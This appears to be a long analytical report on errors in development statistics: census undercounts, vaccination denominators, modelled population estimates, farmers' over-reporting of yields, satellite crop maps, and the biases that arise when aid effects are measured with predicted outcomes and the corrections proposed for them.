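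Censuses miss people, sometimes many. Tatem and Espey (2025), in *Global population data is in crisis*, report that a follow-up survey in South Africa found a likely undercount of more than 30 per cent in the 2022 census. Official totals can also be too high, as in Paraguay, where the latest census found a population a fifth smaller than previously thought. Researchers cannot use the dam comparison to distinguish people the census missed from people the maps put in the wrong place. They would need independent counts for whole districts, because people misplaced within a district are still included in its total.

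### Vaccination coverage with the wrong denominator

Health programmes usually calculate vaccination coverage by dividing the number of vaccinated children by the number of children in the area. Birth records would be the best source for the second number, but *Addressing the challenges of estimating the target population* reports that 14 per cent of Kenyan children born in 2021 were not registered. Kenya and many other countries therefore project the number from an earlier census. If the population figure leaves out a share u of the children, then

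reported coverage = true coverage / (1 − u).

Suppose a valley and a town each have 1,000 infants, and nurses have vaccinated 600 in the valley and 800 in the town. The table shows what happens if the population data leave out 400 of the valley's infants or assign them to the town.

| | Valley | Town | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coverage | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 400 valley infants missing from the data | 100% | 80% | 88% |
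| 400 valley infants assigned to the town | 100% | 57% | 70% |

In both cases officials would send the next vaccination team to the town, although the valley has twice as many unvaccinated infants. If the 400 are only misplaced, combined coverage is still correct, which would wrongly reassure a ministry that looks only at national figures.

Impossible coverage rates are common. *Estimating immunization coverage at the district level*, a study of Ethiopia, calculated coverage for a three-dose infant vaccine. Coverage exceeded 100 per cent in 477 of 1,031 districts with the health information system's own population figures, and in 261 with WorldPop's figures, which were larger on average. A 2019 household survey had put national coverage at 61 per cent. Low population figures are probably not the only cause of rates above 100 per cent, since clinics may report too many doses or vaccinate children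 from neighbouring districts.

### Estimating population without a recent census

Mapping census counts more accurately does not add the people the census missed, so they have to be counted another way. The Democratic Republic of the Congo completed its last census in 1984. *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints* (Boo, Darin and colleagues, 2022) estimates the population of five Congolese provinces from local counts and building footprints, which are the outlines of buildings in satellite images.

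Interviewers first carry out a microcensus, counting everyone in a sample of small areas, typically about three hectares each. Analysts then model how population density varies with the region, the type of settlement and other features, and apply the result to every settled area that interviewers did not visit. Tatem, Boo and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in small area population estimation in the absence of national census data*, describe a common form of the model, which can be written as

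Nᵢ ~ Poisson(Aᵢ × Dᵢ), with log Dᵢ ~ Normal(μᵢ, σ²).

Here Nᵢ is the number of people in place i, Aᵢ is its settled area in hectares and Dᵢ is the number of people per settled hectare. The features of the place determine μᵢ, the expected log density, and σ allows for variation that those features do not explain. A village with 10 settled hectares and 50 people per hectare would have about 500 inhabitants. The model also gives a range for each estimate, which is wider where density is harder to predict.

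The Congolese model had an R² of 0.79 for microcensus areas not used to fit it, according to its published abstract. As with wealth maps, this kind of test gives little information about accuracy in places that interviewers could not reach.

Using existing surveys saves money but can bias the estimates upward, because national household surveys usually give populous areas a higher chance of selection. Suppose all settled areas are the same size, and half have 100 people per hectare while half have 300. If the chance of selection is proportional to population, three-quarters of the sample will come from the denser group. The sample then averages 250 people per hectare instead of the true 200, and the model overestimates the total population by a quarter. Tatem and colleagues report that reweighting can correct this.

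Health campaigns provide other population counts, for instance when workers hand out mosquito nets house to house. These records may omit or duplicate households, or exaggerate their size. In forests, a model that multiplies population density by settled area gives an estimate of zero where trees hide the houses from satellites. Researchers have developed models for partly hidden settlements, but these still have to infer how much of a settlement the satellite missed.

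*High-Resolution Mapping of DTP1–3 and MCV1 Immunization Coverage* estimated the number of unvaccinated Congolese children using population estimates from recent local surveys in 15 provinces and census projections in the other 11. Differences between the provinces' estimates may therefore partly reflect the source of the population data, so officials already have reason to care which kind of population map they use.

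### Tests against later censuses in Zambia and Papua New Guinea

Comparing a population model with a later census is a harder test than comparing it with areas held back from the same survey. In Zambia, researchers produced modelled estimates in 2020, two years before a census whose preliminary total was 19.6 million. Tatem and colleagues report that the correlation between the modelled estimates and the census was above 0.95, and that the estimates tended to be higher. The correlation is encouraging, but a high correlation is easy to achieve when some areas have many more people than others. WorldPop's *Census disaggregated gridded population estimates for Zambia* (2024) describes how WorldPop and Zambia's statistics agency made a new map once the census results were available, by spreading the ward counts over a grid.

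The gap was larger in Papua New Guinea. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen*, an early estimate based partly on structures in satellite images put the population at 17 million, while the government's figure was 11 million. Census officials objected that outside towns, a structure that looks like a house often isn't a household. The government suppressed the report, and a revised estimate came out seven months later. The National Statistical Office's *National Population Estimate 2021* gave 11.78 million. Its sources included household data from a mosquito-net campaign and a listing of urban structures.

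The 2024 census then counted 10.19 million people, according to the National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). The population had grown by 2.6 per cent a year since 2011, which implies about 9.4 million in 2021. The revised model's estimate for 2021 was about 25 per cent higher than that. Even without adjusting for growth, the 2021 estimate exceeded the 2024 count by 26 per cent in the mountainous Highlands region and by 10 per cent in the rest of the country.

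This pattern could mean that the model counted too many rural structures as homes, or that census workers missed people in remote mountain villages. The census is not reliable enough to settle the question. Counting was due to take weeks but ran from June to October because of transport and communication difficulties, and an academic in the country said it failed to meet United Nations standards, according to RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025). A careful recount of randomly chosen villages would show whether the model or the census was closer, if the sample included the hardest places to reach.

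## Farm yields in Uganda and Ethiopia: errors in what farmers report

A farm's yield is its harvest divided by the area of land it came from, usually in kilograms per hectare. Governments use yields to decide which farmers to support, and researchers use them to train and test satellite maps of farm output. Most surveys ask farmers for their harvest and land area. When researchers in Uganda and Ethiopia weighed harvests, they found that farmers had typically reported much more than they grew, with the largest percentage errors on the smallest plots. A larger sample or a better algorithm cannot remove this measurement bias, because the error is in the yields used as labels.

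### Measuring harvests and fields

Farmers usually report a harvest weeks or months afterwards, in bags or other local units that analysts convert to kilograms. For maize, the conversion depends on whether the crop was green or dry and whether it was still on the cob. Farmers may also round, forget an early harvest, or understate what they have to avoid taxes or qualify for benefits.

The main alternative to farmers' reports is a crop cut, in which an interviewer marks out a small square at a random spot in the field, often 4 metres by 4, then harvests it and weighs the dried grain. Harvesting the whole plot is more accurate but costs too much for most surveys.

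Farmers in Ethiopia often report plot area in *timad*, the amount of land that oxen can plough in a day, which varies with the slope, the soil and the animals. Interviewers can instead walk around the plot with a GPS device, or measure every side and corner with a rope and compass. The rope and compass method is slower but more reliable on very small plots.

### How rounding favours small plots

Suppose every plot truly yields 1,000 kg per hectare, and farmers report their harvest in 100 kg bags, counting a partly filled bag as full.

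| Plot size | True harvest | Reported harvest | Reported yield per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 ha | 60 kg | 100 kg | 1,667 kg |
| 0.24 ha | 240 kg | 300 kg | 1,250 kg |
| 0.96 ha | 960 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,042 kg |

The smallest plot now appears 60 per cent more productive than the largest. Economists call this the inverse relationship. Alexander Chayanov described it among Russian peasants in the 1920s and Amartya Sen in India in 1962, and many surveys have found it since. The usual explanations are that small farmers put more work into each hectare because they have few other ways to earn money, or that small plots have better soil. If the relationship is real, dividing large farms among small farmers could raise output as well as reduce inequality.

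### Weighing the harvest in Uganda and Ethiopia

*A new spin on an old debate* (Gourlay, Kilic and Lobell, 2019) compared farmers' reports in eastern Uganda with crop cuts, full harvests and satellite estimates. The study followed 440 maize-growing households through the 2015 and 2016 seasons, using one randomly chosen plot from each and measuring all plot areas by GPS.

Yields reported by farmers averaged at least 85 per cent higher than the other three measures in both seasons, according to the World Bank's *A new twist on the inverse scale-productivity relationship in African agriculture*, a summary by two of the researchers. Reported yields fell as plots got larger, but yields based on the other measures did not. The researchers controlled for soil fertility and the possibility that crops grow better at plot edges. They trace the over-reporting to rounding, to farmers leaving out crop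 damage, and to the difficulty of adding up several harvests of green and dry maize.

The averages make the typical error look larger than it was. Lobell, Azzari and colleagues (2018), in *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground*, give these yields for the 2016 season, in kilograms per hectare:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer's report | 1,826 | 784 |
| Crop cut | 728 | 595 |
| Full harvest | 676 | 511 |

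A few extreme reports pulled up the mean reported yield. Of the 252 plots with usable reports, 11 had reported yields above 5,000 kg, and 8 of those were smaller than 0.05 hectares. The reports were also a poor guide to which plots had high yields. Their correlation with crop-cut yields was 0.04, or 0.28 without the extreme values.

The full harvests are less clear evidence against the inverse relationship than the summary suggests. In a regression by Lobell and colleagues that included all types of maize plot, doubling a plot's area went with a full-harvest yield about 220 kg per hectare lower and a satellite estimate about 40 kg lower, while crop-cut yields did not fall. These amounts assume that they measured yields in tonnes, as the size of their figures implies. Edges may explain part of the difference, because small plots have more edge for their size and a crop cut can miss it. GPS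 errors may also contribute. If the device overstates a plot's area, the plot looks larger and less productive, whereas a crop cut uses a square of known size.

In *Land productivity and plot size*, Desiere and Jolliffe (2018) ran a similar test with a national survey of rural Ethiopia. The inverse relationship between plot size and yield was strong when they used farmers' reports and disappeared when they used crop cuts. *The inverse productivity size relationship* (Desiere 2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes the data, which include 5,920 crop cuts of 19 crops from two survey rounds. Farmers reported their harvests on average 77 days after the crop cut in one round and 98 days in the other.

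In the second round, the median maize yield reported by farmers fell from over 2,000 kg per hectare on the smallest quarter of plots to 1,000 on the largest quarter, whereas yields measured by crop cuts rose with plot size. The conclusion holds only if errors in crop cuts do not depend on plot size. This is plausible but hard to check on the smallest quarter of plots, which averaged 150 square metres.

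### When correcting one error makes the estimate worse

Farmers also misjudge the size of their plots. Abay, Abate and colleagues (2018), in *Correlated Non-Classical Measurement Errors*, compared farmers' reports on Ethiopian wheat plots with crop cuts for the harvest and rope-and-compass measurements for the area. On plots of up to 0.125 hectares, farmers overstated the area by 150 per cent and the harvest by 250 per cent on average. On plots above 1 hectare, they understated the area by 28 per cent and overstated the harvest by 44 per cent.

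The researchers then estimated the relationship between plot size and yield on 360 plots, using each combination of measures. The slope is the percentage change in yield when area increases by 1 per cent. The last column shows the implied effect of doubling the area.

| Harvest | Area | Slope | Yield on a plot twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop cut | Rope and compass | −0.104 | 7% lower |
| Farmer's report | Farmer's report | −0.187 | 12% lower |
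| Crop cut | Farmer's report | −0.579 | 33% lower |
| Farmer's report | Rope and compass | −0.668 | 37% lower |

Correcting both errors gives the best estimate. The estimate based entirely on farmers' reports is much closer to it than an estimate that corrects only one error, whichever error that is.

The last row follows from simple algebra. Write x for the logarithm of true area, and suppose that log yield changes with x at a rate b. If the error in the reported log harvest changes with x at a rate r, then

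slope with true area and reported harvest = b + r.

In the Ethiopian data, b is −0.104 and r is −0.564, which add up to −0.668. Most of the apparent advantage of small plots therefore comes from r, which measures how much over-reporting shrinks as plots get larger.

Dividing the reported harvest by the farmer's own figure for area can cancel part of this error. In a hypothetical example, a farmer with 0.1 hectares harvests 100 kg but reports 0.2 hectares and 200 kg, while a farmer with 1 hectare correctly reports 1,000 kg. Both reported yields are 1,000 kg per hectare, which is correct. If a surveyor corrects the area with GPS but keeps the reported harvest, the small plot appears to yield 2,000 kg per hectare.

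Correcting only the harvest causes a different problem, because errors in the reported area can no longer cancel errors in the reported harvest. Suppose two plots both cover 0.5 hectares and produce 500 kg, but one farmer reports 0.25 hectares and the other 1 hectare. Dividing the weighed harvests by the reported areas gives 2,000 kg per hectare for the plot reported as smaller and 500 for the other. If each farmer had misreported the harvest by the same factor as the area, dividing the reported harvests by the reported areas would have given the correct yield of 1,000 for both plots.

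The errors in reported area and harvest cancel only partly. Among Ethiopian plots of the same true size, farmers who overstated their area by 10 per cent more than others overstated their harvest by about 4 per cent more. The reports also distorted other relationships. By direct measurement, plots with poor soil yielded about 30 per cent less than fertile ones, but in the farmers' reports the gap was only 19 per cent. An analyst can't count on the two errors offsetting each other in another country or for another question.

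Wheat yields may fall slightly as plots get larger, though far less than the partly corrected data suggest. Abay and colleagues describe the best estimate of the slope, −0.104, as statistically insignificant, but its margin of error runs from roughly −0.23 to +0.02. With controls only for the village, the slope was −0.083 and statistically significant.

*Revisiting the size–productivity relationship with imperfect measures of production and plot size* compares six ways of measuring output with six ways of measuring area. There too, errors in the two measures together fully explained the inverse relationship. The study also found that some "gold standard" methods have systematic errors.

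### Whether small farms still have an advantage

Some researchers still find that smaller fields or farms yield more. *Beyond the "inverse relationship"* compared reported areas with GPS measurements for a national sample of maize plots in Zambia, and using the GPS areas strengthened the relationship. If the harvest figures still came from farmers' reports, this is weak evidence that smaller plots really yield more, because correcting only the area also strengthened the relationship in Ethiopia.

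In the Zambian study, farmers seem to choose their inputs according to the areas they wrongly believe they have. A farmer who thinks a small field is larger than it is may buy too much seed and fertiliser for it. The field would then actually produce more per hectare, so part of the inverse relationship could be real even though a measurement error caused it.

In Uganda, Aragón, Restuccia and Rud (2019) found that output per hectare falls with farm size, and they reject measurement error as the reason. But they also found that larger farms are more productive once all inputs are taken into account, so yield alone can't show which farm uses its resources better. For example, a farm that gets 1,200 kg from a hectare with 100 days of work has a higher yield than one that gets 1,000 kg with 50 days, but it produces only 12 kg per day of work, compared with 20 kg.

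These economists compared whole farms, while the Ugandan and Ethiopian crop-cut studies compared plots. Land reform changes the size of farms, and a large farm can consist of many small plots, so a finding about plots may not hold for farms.

The crop-cut results weaken the argument that giving land to small farmers would raise output. The World Bank summary also says they support policies that limit the subdivision of land, but the yields alone don't support that conclusion. If yield is the same on plots of every size, neither splitting nor merging plots changes output. Merging them might still save labour or make machinery practical, but that would need separate evidence.

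There are also reasons other than high yields to help small farmers. According to the World Bank summary, women and poorer farmers more often manage small plots, and the poorest farmers' true yields may be lower than earlier surveys suggested. Biased reports could exclude these farmers from help. In the example with the bags, a programme for farmers who get less than 1,100 kg per hectare would accept only the farmer with the largest plot, although all three have the same true yield.

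Plot or farm size is also an unreliable substitute for measuring productivity. Aragón, Restuccia and Rud (2022) found that productivity varies widely among farms of similar size, so a programme that used size to find the most productive farmers would often choose the wrong ones.

### Satellite yield maps and their labels

Researchers make yield maps much as they make wealth maps, but the labels are yields from surveyed plots and the images show how green the plants were on particular dates. If the labels are farmers' reports that average 85 per cent too high, the map's yields will also be too high by about the same amount on average. If the images also show which fields are small, the model can learn to predict especially high yields there.

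Testing such a map on other farmers' reports would not expose the problem, because high agreement may only mean that the model has learned the bias in the reports. In the example with the bags, a map that predicted 1,667, 1,250 and 1,042 kg for the three plots would match the survey perfectly, while a map that correctly predicted 1,000 kg for each would appear to have large errors.

Random label errors do much less harm, as Lobell and colleagues showed in Uganda. They trained one model on full harvests and another on crop cuts, using plots of at least 0.1 hectares planted only with maize.

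| Labels used for training | R² against crop cuts | R² against full harvests |
|---|---|---|
| Full harvests | not reported | 0.55 |
| Crop cuts | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Simulated crops, no field data | not reported | 0.54 |

The model trained on crop cuts seemed poor when tested on crop cuts, but it predicted full harvests almost as well as the model trained on full harvests. A crop cut covered about 6 per cent of a typical plot, so its yield estimate was often too high or too low, but these errors largely averaged out. Noise in the labels can therefore make a map seem less accurate than it is, while bias can make it seem more accurate.

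The researchers tested the models on mostly the same plots they had trained them on, which favours the models in the first two rows. The third model avoids this problem because its labels came from a computer simulation of maize growth. However, it overestimated yields by about 1,000 kg per hectare, when the average full harvest was under 700 kg. A map made with this model could help rank fields but would badly overstate how much food an area produces.

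These results also leave out most of the fields in the study. Only 124 of the 463 plots had maize alone, and 46 per cent of all plots were smaller than 0.1 hectares. On the larger plots that combined maize with beans or groundnuts, the satellite estimates explained about 20 per cent of the variation in maize yields, and less than 10 per cent where farmers also grew cassava, which can stand taller than the maize. Poorer farmers are more likely to be left out of a map that works only on larger, single-crop fields.

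A survey can reduce the bias without weighing every harvest. An experiment with sorghum in Mali also found over-reporting on small plots, and the World Bank has considered adding crop cuts for selected crops to its surveys. Analysts could use the crop cuts to correct the other reports by plot size, but if reported and measured yields were as weakly correlated as in Uganda, the figure for any one plot would still be unreliable.

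### What a survey must record for a crop map

A crop-type map needs simpler labels than a yield map, because farmers only have to name what they planted. The main difficulty is linking each answer to the right piece of land. A model trained on the wrong place learns the wrong pattern, as with the shifted locations in household surveys, but for crop maps an error of only 10 or 20 metres can cause this.

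Azzari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Requirements for Surveys to Support Satellite-Based Crop Type Mapping*, tested how many plots and what location data a survey needs. They trained random forests on surveys from Malawi and Ethiopia to classify land as maize or another crop. In Malawi they had the full boundary of every plot, so they could simulate surveys that recorded less location data. They combined seven ways of using location data with 50 sample sizes, five minimum plot sizes and three types of satellite data, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 26,250 tests.

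Recording the full plot boundary gave the best results, provided that the researchers averaged the satellite data over the whole plot. Recording all the corners worked nearly as well. A single point at the centre did worse with large samples, and a single corner was usually worse still, probably because the image at a corner often includes the neighbour's field. Many existing surveys recorded only a corner.

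Map accuracy stopped improving much at around 4,000 plots. About 3,000 plots with full boundaries were as useful as 7,000 with a single corner, so walking around fields is a better use of a survey team's time than visiting more of them. If a team cannot visit 1,000 plots, recording several points from each plot helps more. Leaving small plots out of the training data usually made the maps worse, and adding radar images to ordinary ones did not make the maps better.

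The best models classified up to 75 per cent of plots correctly, but this overstates their skill because maize is so common in Malawi. If 70 of 100 plots have maize, labelling every plot as maize is 70 per cent accurate. On a stricter measure, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the models typically levelled off between 0.20 and 0.28, depending on the location data.

Small differences in accuracy led to large differences in estimated area. Models trained with poorer location data put Malawi's maize area 8 to 24 per cent (160,000 to 470,000 hectares) higher than the best model did. The best model's total, about 2 million hectares, is also an estimate. Azzari and colleagues had no objective data for choosing the confidence threshold for labelling a pixel as maize, so they set it at 60 per cent instead of the usual 50 to limit overcounting.

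The label's definition may also inflate the total. The researchers counted a plot as maize if it contained any maize at all, so the whole area of a cassava field with a few rows of maize counts as maize. A ministry that multiplied this area by an average yield from single-crop fields would overestimate the national maize harvest, even if every farmer had named the crops correctly.

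## Measuring the effect of aid with predicted outcomes

Governments and donors want to know whether a programme that paid people made them better off. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets help and researchers later compare the two groups. The follow-up survey is usually the expensive part, so evaluators would like to predict people's outcomes from phone records or satellite images instead. A model trained on a few thousand interviews could estimate the welfare of everyone in a trial at little extra cost. The research network J-PAL points out in *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact* that such data are often faster to obtain and can cover people whom surveys miss.

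### Differences between people and changes over time

A model can be good at distinguishing rich people from poor ones and still fail to detect that someone has become less poor. Suppose people in the north of a country consume $1 a day on average and people in the south consume $2. A model that predicts consumption from where people make calls will be fairly accurate across the country. But if a programme raises a northern family's consumption to $1.50, the family still calls from the north, so the model still predicts $1.

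The phone model that chose Novissi's recipients in Togo got much of its accuracy from location. Satellite models have a similar weakness, because roofs and roads reflect what a community has built over many years and hardly change after a few months of extra income. *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?* (Proctor, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) found that such models predict about half of the variation in ground measurements on average. But a model that predicts half of the variation between places may predict much less of the change in any one place.

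### The Novissi trial

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of evidence using Novissi's rural payments. The study covered 49,083 people who had registered by January 2021 and whom the phone model had ranked as poor enough to qualify. A lottery selected 27,673 of them to receive five monthly payments straight away, of about $15.50 each for women and $13 for men. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021, and nobody told them beforehand that the money was coming.

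In May 2021, before the second group received anything, interviewers called 24,294 of the numbers and completed 9,511 usable interviews. The interviewers did not know who had been paid and did not mention Novissi until the end of each interview. The researchers combined the answers into seven indices and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in the unpaid group differ from one another.

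The researchers then estimated the same effects from phone records, using two models. They trained the first on a survey conducted before the payments, in September 2020, and used it to predict outcomes from phone use during the payment period. They trained the second on the May 2021 interviews. With each model, they predicted outcomes for 48,759 people and compared the average predictions for the two groups.

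| Outcome | Effect in the survey | Phone records, model trained before payments | Phone records, model trained after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | no data | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| Financial health | 0.026 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| Access to health care | 0.010 | no data | 0.021 |
| All seven indices combined | 0.061 | no data | 0.015 |

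The survey showed small gains. An effect of 0.064 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the unpaid group to about the 53rd percentile. The evidence is strong for food security and mental health but weaker for perceived economic status. That result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and was no longer significant at that level after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. The effects on financial health and access to health care could be due to chance.

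The phone records showed almost none of these effects. With the first model, none of the phone-based estimates was positive. With the second, only the estimates for mental health and access to health care were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, and the survey had found no clear effect on access to health care. For food security, the gap between the phone estimates and the survey estimate is unlikely to be due to chance. For perceived economic status, the second model's estimate is compatible with the survey's because both have wide margins of error.

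The paper's journal version, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern for estimates based on predictions alone. According to J-PAL, the two positive phone-based effects are slightly larger there, at 0.030 for mental health and 0.031 for access to health care. The main addition is a method that combines the predictions with outcome data collected after the payments. This method gives effects similar to the survey's. The 2023 version used interviews from after the payments only to train a model, whose predictions then replaced the interview answers.

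The survey is also an imperfect benchmark. Men answered 40 per cent of the phone numbers that women had registered. In the Savanes region, where most recipients lived, a separate government payment in February 2021 went to more people in the unpaid group than in the paid one, which may have reduced the measured effect.

### Why the phone records missed the gains

The models could hardly predict the outcomes that had improved. The model trained before the payments explained 14 per cent of the variation in proxy means test scores but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in food security. For the model trained afterwards, the figures were 5 and 0.8 per cent.

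Aiken and colleagues considered whether noisy survey answers were to blame. They argue that the survey was precise enough to detect the programme's effects, but this is weak evidence, because an average over thousands of people can be precise even when each person's answer is not. Their second test is more convincing because they knew without error who had received the payments. They trained a model to predict this from phone records, and it scored about 0.52, when guessing would score 0.5, so the payments had changed people's phone habits very little.

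The people in the trial were also similar to one another, because the programme had selected them for being poor. That makes any prediction harder, but it doesn't explain why the models predicted food security so much worse than the proxy means test score. Geography may be the reason. The test score varied 8 to 15 times as much between cantons as within them, while the other outcomes varied only 1.3 to 2.1 times as much. Where someone lives is therefore much less useful for predicting whether they have enough to eat.

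The researchers tried using only the two weeks after the first payment, measuring changes in phone use instead of its level, and studying Savanes separately, where the survey effects were largest, but none of this helped. The effects of larger programmes may be easier to detect. In a Kenyan trial that they cite, one-time payments of $1,000 had similar effects on housing in satellite-based estimates and in surveys, although the satellite estimates were noisier. Families can spend that much on a new roof, which is visible from above.

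### How shrinkage weakens an estimated effect

Even if a satellite model does respond to changes in wealth, it will usually understate them, because its predictions shrink toward the mean. Write Y for a village's true wealth and Ŷ for the prediction, and suppose that

Ŷ = kY + m + e,

where k is between 0 and 1, m is a constant and e is noise unrelated to the programme. The estimated effect is the average prediction for villages in the programme minus the average for the others. The constant m is the same in both groups and cancels out. The noise e also has the same average in both groups, apart from chance. What remains is

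estimated effect = k × (average Y with the programme − average Y without it) = k × true effect.

If k is 0.6, m is 12 and villages without the programme have a true average of 30 points, their average prediction is 0.6 × 30 + 12 = 30. If the programme raises wealth by 5 points, the villages that received it have a true average of 35 but an average prediction of 33, so the evaluators report a gain of 3 points.

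Adding villages to the trial makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With a standard error of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 4 and excludes the true value of 5. The estimate would also mislead a donor comparing costs. At $100 per household, the programme costs $20 per point of wealth, but the estimate implies $33.

The mistake is common. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) surveyed papers published in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that used satellite images or similar data to measure outcomes. Half of them trained a model on one sample, used it to predict outcomes in another and compared the average predictions.

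If k differs between groups, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose a programme raises wealth by 10 points in hill villages, where k is 0.2, and lowers it by 5 points in an equal number of villages on the plain, where k is 0.8. The true average effect is a gain of 2.5 points. The predictions show a gain of 2 points in the hills and a loss of 4 on the plain, an average loss of 1 point.

In *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026) reanalysed four earlier papers and also found substantial bias. The bias was worst when the predicted variable was used to explain an outcome rather than as the outcome itself, as when researchers use predicted wealth to explain school attendance. In the 2023 version, Proctor and colleagues reported that more than three-quarters of their 95 per cent confidence intervals missed the true value, when only one in twenty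 should.

### Four ways to correct the estimate

Researchers have proposed several corrections, which differ mainly in the data they need. Prediction-powered inference needs new measurements of the outcome. Interviewers visit a random sample of the people in the trial, and analysts use it to estimate how far the predictions are off in each group. The corrected effect is

(average prediction, treated − average prediction, untreated) − (average error, treated − average error, untreated),

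where the error is the prediction minus the measured value. In the example above, interviews would show that predictions are 2 points too low in the treated villages and correct on average in the others. The corrected effect is 3 − (−2 − 0) = 5 points.

This works even if k is unknown or the programme has changed the model's errors, because analysts estimate the errors separately for each group. It fails if the people interviewed are not representative of the trial, and it can be very imprecise if there are few of them. Suppose wealth has a standard deviation of 19 points and interviewers measure 200 villages in each group. Comparing the survey values alone gives a standard error of 1.9 points. Adding predictions for thousands of other villages, with an R² of 0.75, reduces the standard error to about 1, the same as surveying four times as many villages.

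If R² is close to zero, the predictions add almost nothing, and the corrected estimate is essentially the estimate from the survey alone. This probably explains much of the agreement in the 2025 version of the Togo study. With an R² of 0.008 for food security, even the most efficient way of combining the predictions with the survey data would narrow the margin of error by less than 1 per cent. The agreement therefore shows that outcome data can correct the estimate, but not that the phone records contributed much to it.

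Loss adjustment changes how the model learns, and needs no new data. Ratledge and colleagues developed it for a satellite study of electricity access in Uganda. Ordinary training minimises the mean squared error. Their method divides the training places into fifths by measured wealth, calculates the average error B in each fifth, and minimises

mean squared error + λ × (the largest B²).

If predictions are 6 points too high in the poorest fifth and 8 points too low in the richest, the penalty is 64λ. The model can reduce the penalty by spreading out its predictions, which makes them somewhat less accurate overall. An evaluator who downloads a finished map cannot apply the penalty, because only the model's builder can add it. The method also fails if the errors within the trial area differ from those in the training data.

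Linear calibration, the form of recalibration that divides by a k estimated from the original survey, also works on a finished map. Here it turns 3 points into 3 / 0.6 = 5. The standard error grows in the same proportion, so calibration corrects the size of an effect but can't make an insignificant one significant. The k must also hold in the trial area. A model that mainly distinguishes towns from villages may have a k of 0.6 across a country but only 0.3 among the villages in a trial. The map would then show a true gain of 5 points as 1.5, and dividing by 0.6 would raise that to only 2.5, half the true effect.

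Tweedie's correction uses the distribution of the predictions to decide how far to move each one. Pettersson and colleagues, who adapted it for wealth maps, give the formula

corrected prediction = (ŷ + σ² × s(ŷ)) / k,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and s(ŷ) is the slope of the logarithm of the predictions' density at ŷ. This slope is positive below the most common prediction and negative above it.

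The formula does not quite match the tests the researchers ran. If analysts estimate the density separately for treated and untreated places, as the proof requires, s averages zero within each group. It then does not affect the difference between the groups, and the result is the same as with linear calibration. In the tests, the researchers set k to 1 and estimated the density from the training data. Adding the s term would then usually pull predictions even closer to the middle. Since their corrected predictions were more spread out, they presumably subtracted it.

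Subtracting reverses the shrinkage in a simple case. Suppose predictions follow a bell curve centred on 30 with a variance of 60, and the errors have a variance of 40. The slope at ŷ is −(ŷ − 30) / 60, so a prediction of 33 rises by 40 × 3 / 60 = 2 points, to 35. With a bell curve, this is again the same as dividing by a k of 0.6. With a lopsided distribution, the correction moves some predictions more than others, which a single k cannot do. The correction requires no new survey, but it assumes that errors are equally large everywhere and unrelated to the programme, and it is less reliable in small samples.

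### Tests on simulated and African data

Pettersson and colleagues first compared the methods in a simulation with 51 true effects between −2 and 2. The slope in the table is how much the estimate rises when the true effect rises by 1, so an unbiased method has a slope of 1.

| Method | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Loss adjustment | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% new labels | 0.99 | 0.19 |
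| Linear calibration | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The model's R² was about 0.5, so an uncorrected slope of 0.54 is close to what shrinkage alone would produce. Linear calibration did nearly as well as Tweedie's correction. But the simulation favours both methods because a fixed formula generated each artificial image from the outcome alone. The treatment could therefore change an image only by changing the outcome, an assumption that a real programme may violate.

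They then used satellite images and an asset index from 0 to 100 for about 69,000 survey clusters in Africa. The ordinary models had an R² of about 0.75 and an average k of 0.79. Loss adjustment worked much better here than in the simulation. It raised k to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70. When they averaged wealth by district, Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. Among districts with at least 100 clusters, the slope was 0.99.

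The last test used aid projects funded by the World Bank and the Chinese government. For each funder and sector, the researchers compared the wealth of villages in districts that had received a project 3 to 8 years earlier with that of villages elsewhere. They calculated the difference once with surveyed wealth and once with predicted wealth. On a measure of agreement between the two results, where 1 is perfect, uncorrected predictions scored 0.958, prediction-powered inference with 10 per cent new labels 0.981, and Tweedie's correction 0.998. The average errors were 0.69, 0.73 and 0.57 points, respectively. With more new labels, prediction-powered inference did better than Tweedie's correction.

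These differences are not credible as effects of aid. Villages in districts with Chinese health projects were 19.7 points richer than the comparison villages, more than the standard deviation of wealth across the whole dataset. The projects probably went to districts that were already richer or more urban. The test therefore shows that corrected predictions can reproduce differences in wealth between places, which satellite models are good at, but it does not show that they can detect a change over time. After adjustment for country, survey year and whether a place was urban, the correction still removed the bias, but it lowered the total error only in comparisons with more than 200 treated clusters.

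The researchers also split the clusters at random, which makes the test easier than one in a region without surveys. They acknowledge that their methods address only shrinkage and that the corrected predictions may still be biased in other ways.

### When a programme changes the signal

Linear calibration and Tweedie's correction assume that a change in wealth caused by the programme affects the image in the same way as an equal difference in wealth between two places. Programmes can violate this assumption in two ways.

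A programme may change the signal without changing the outcome. Suppose a charity replaces thatched roofs with metal ones, incomes stay the same, and the model's predictions rise by 6 points because metal roofs are usually a sign of higher income. In general, if a programme shifts predictions directly by d points, then

estimated effect = k × true effect + d,
effect after dividing by k = true effect + d / k.

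If the true effect is zero, d is 6 and k is 0.6, calibration increases the false gain from 6 points to 10.

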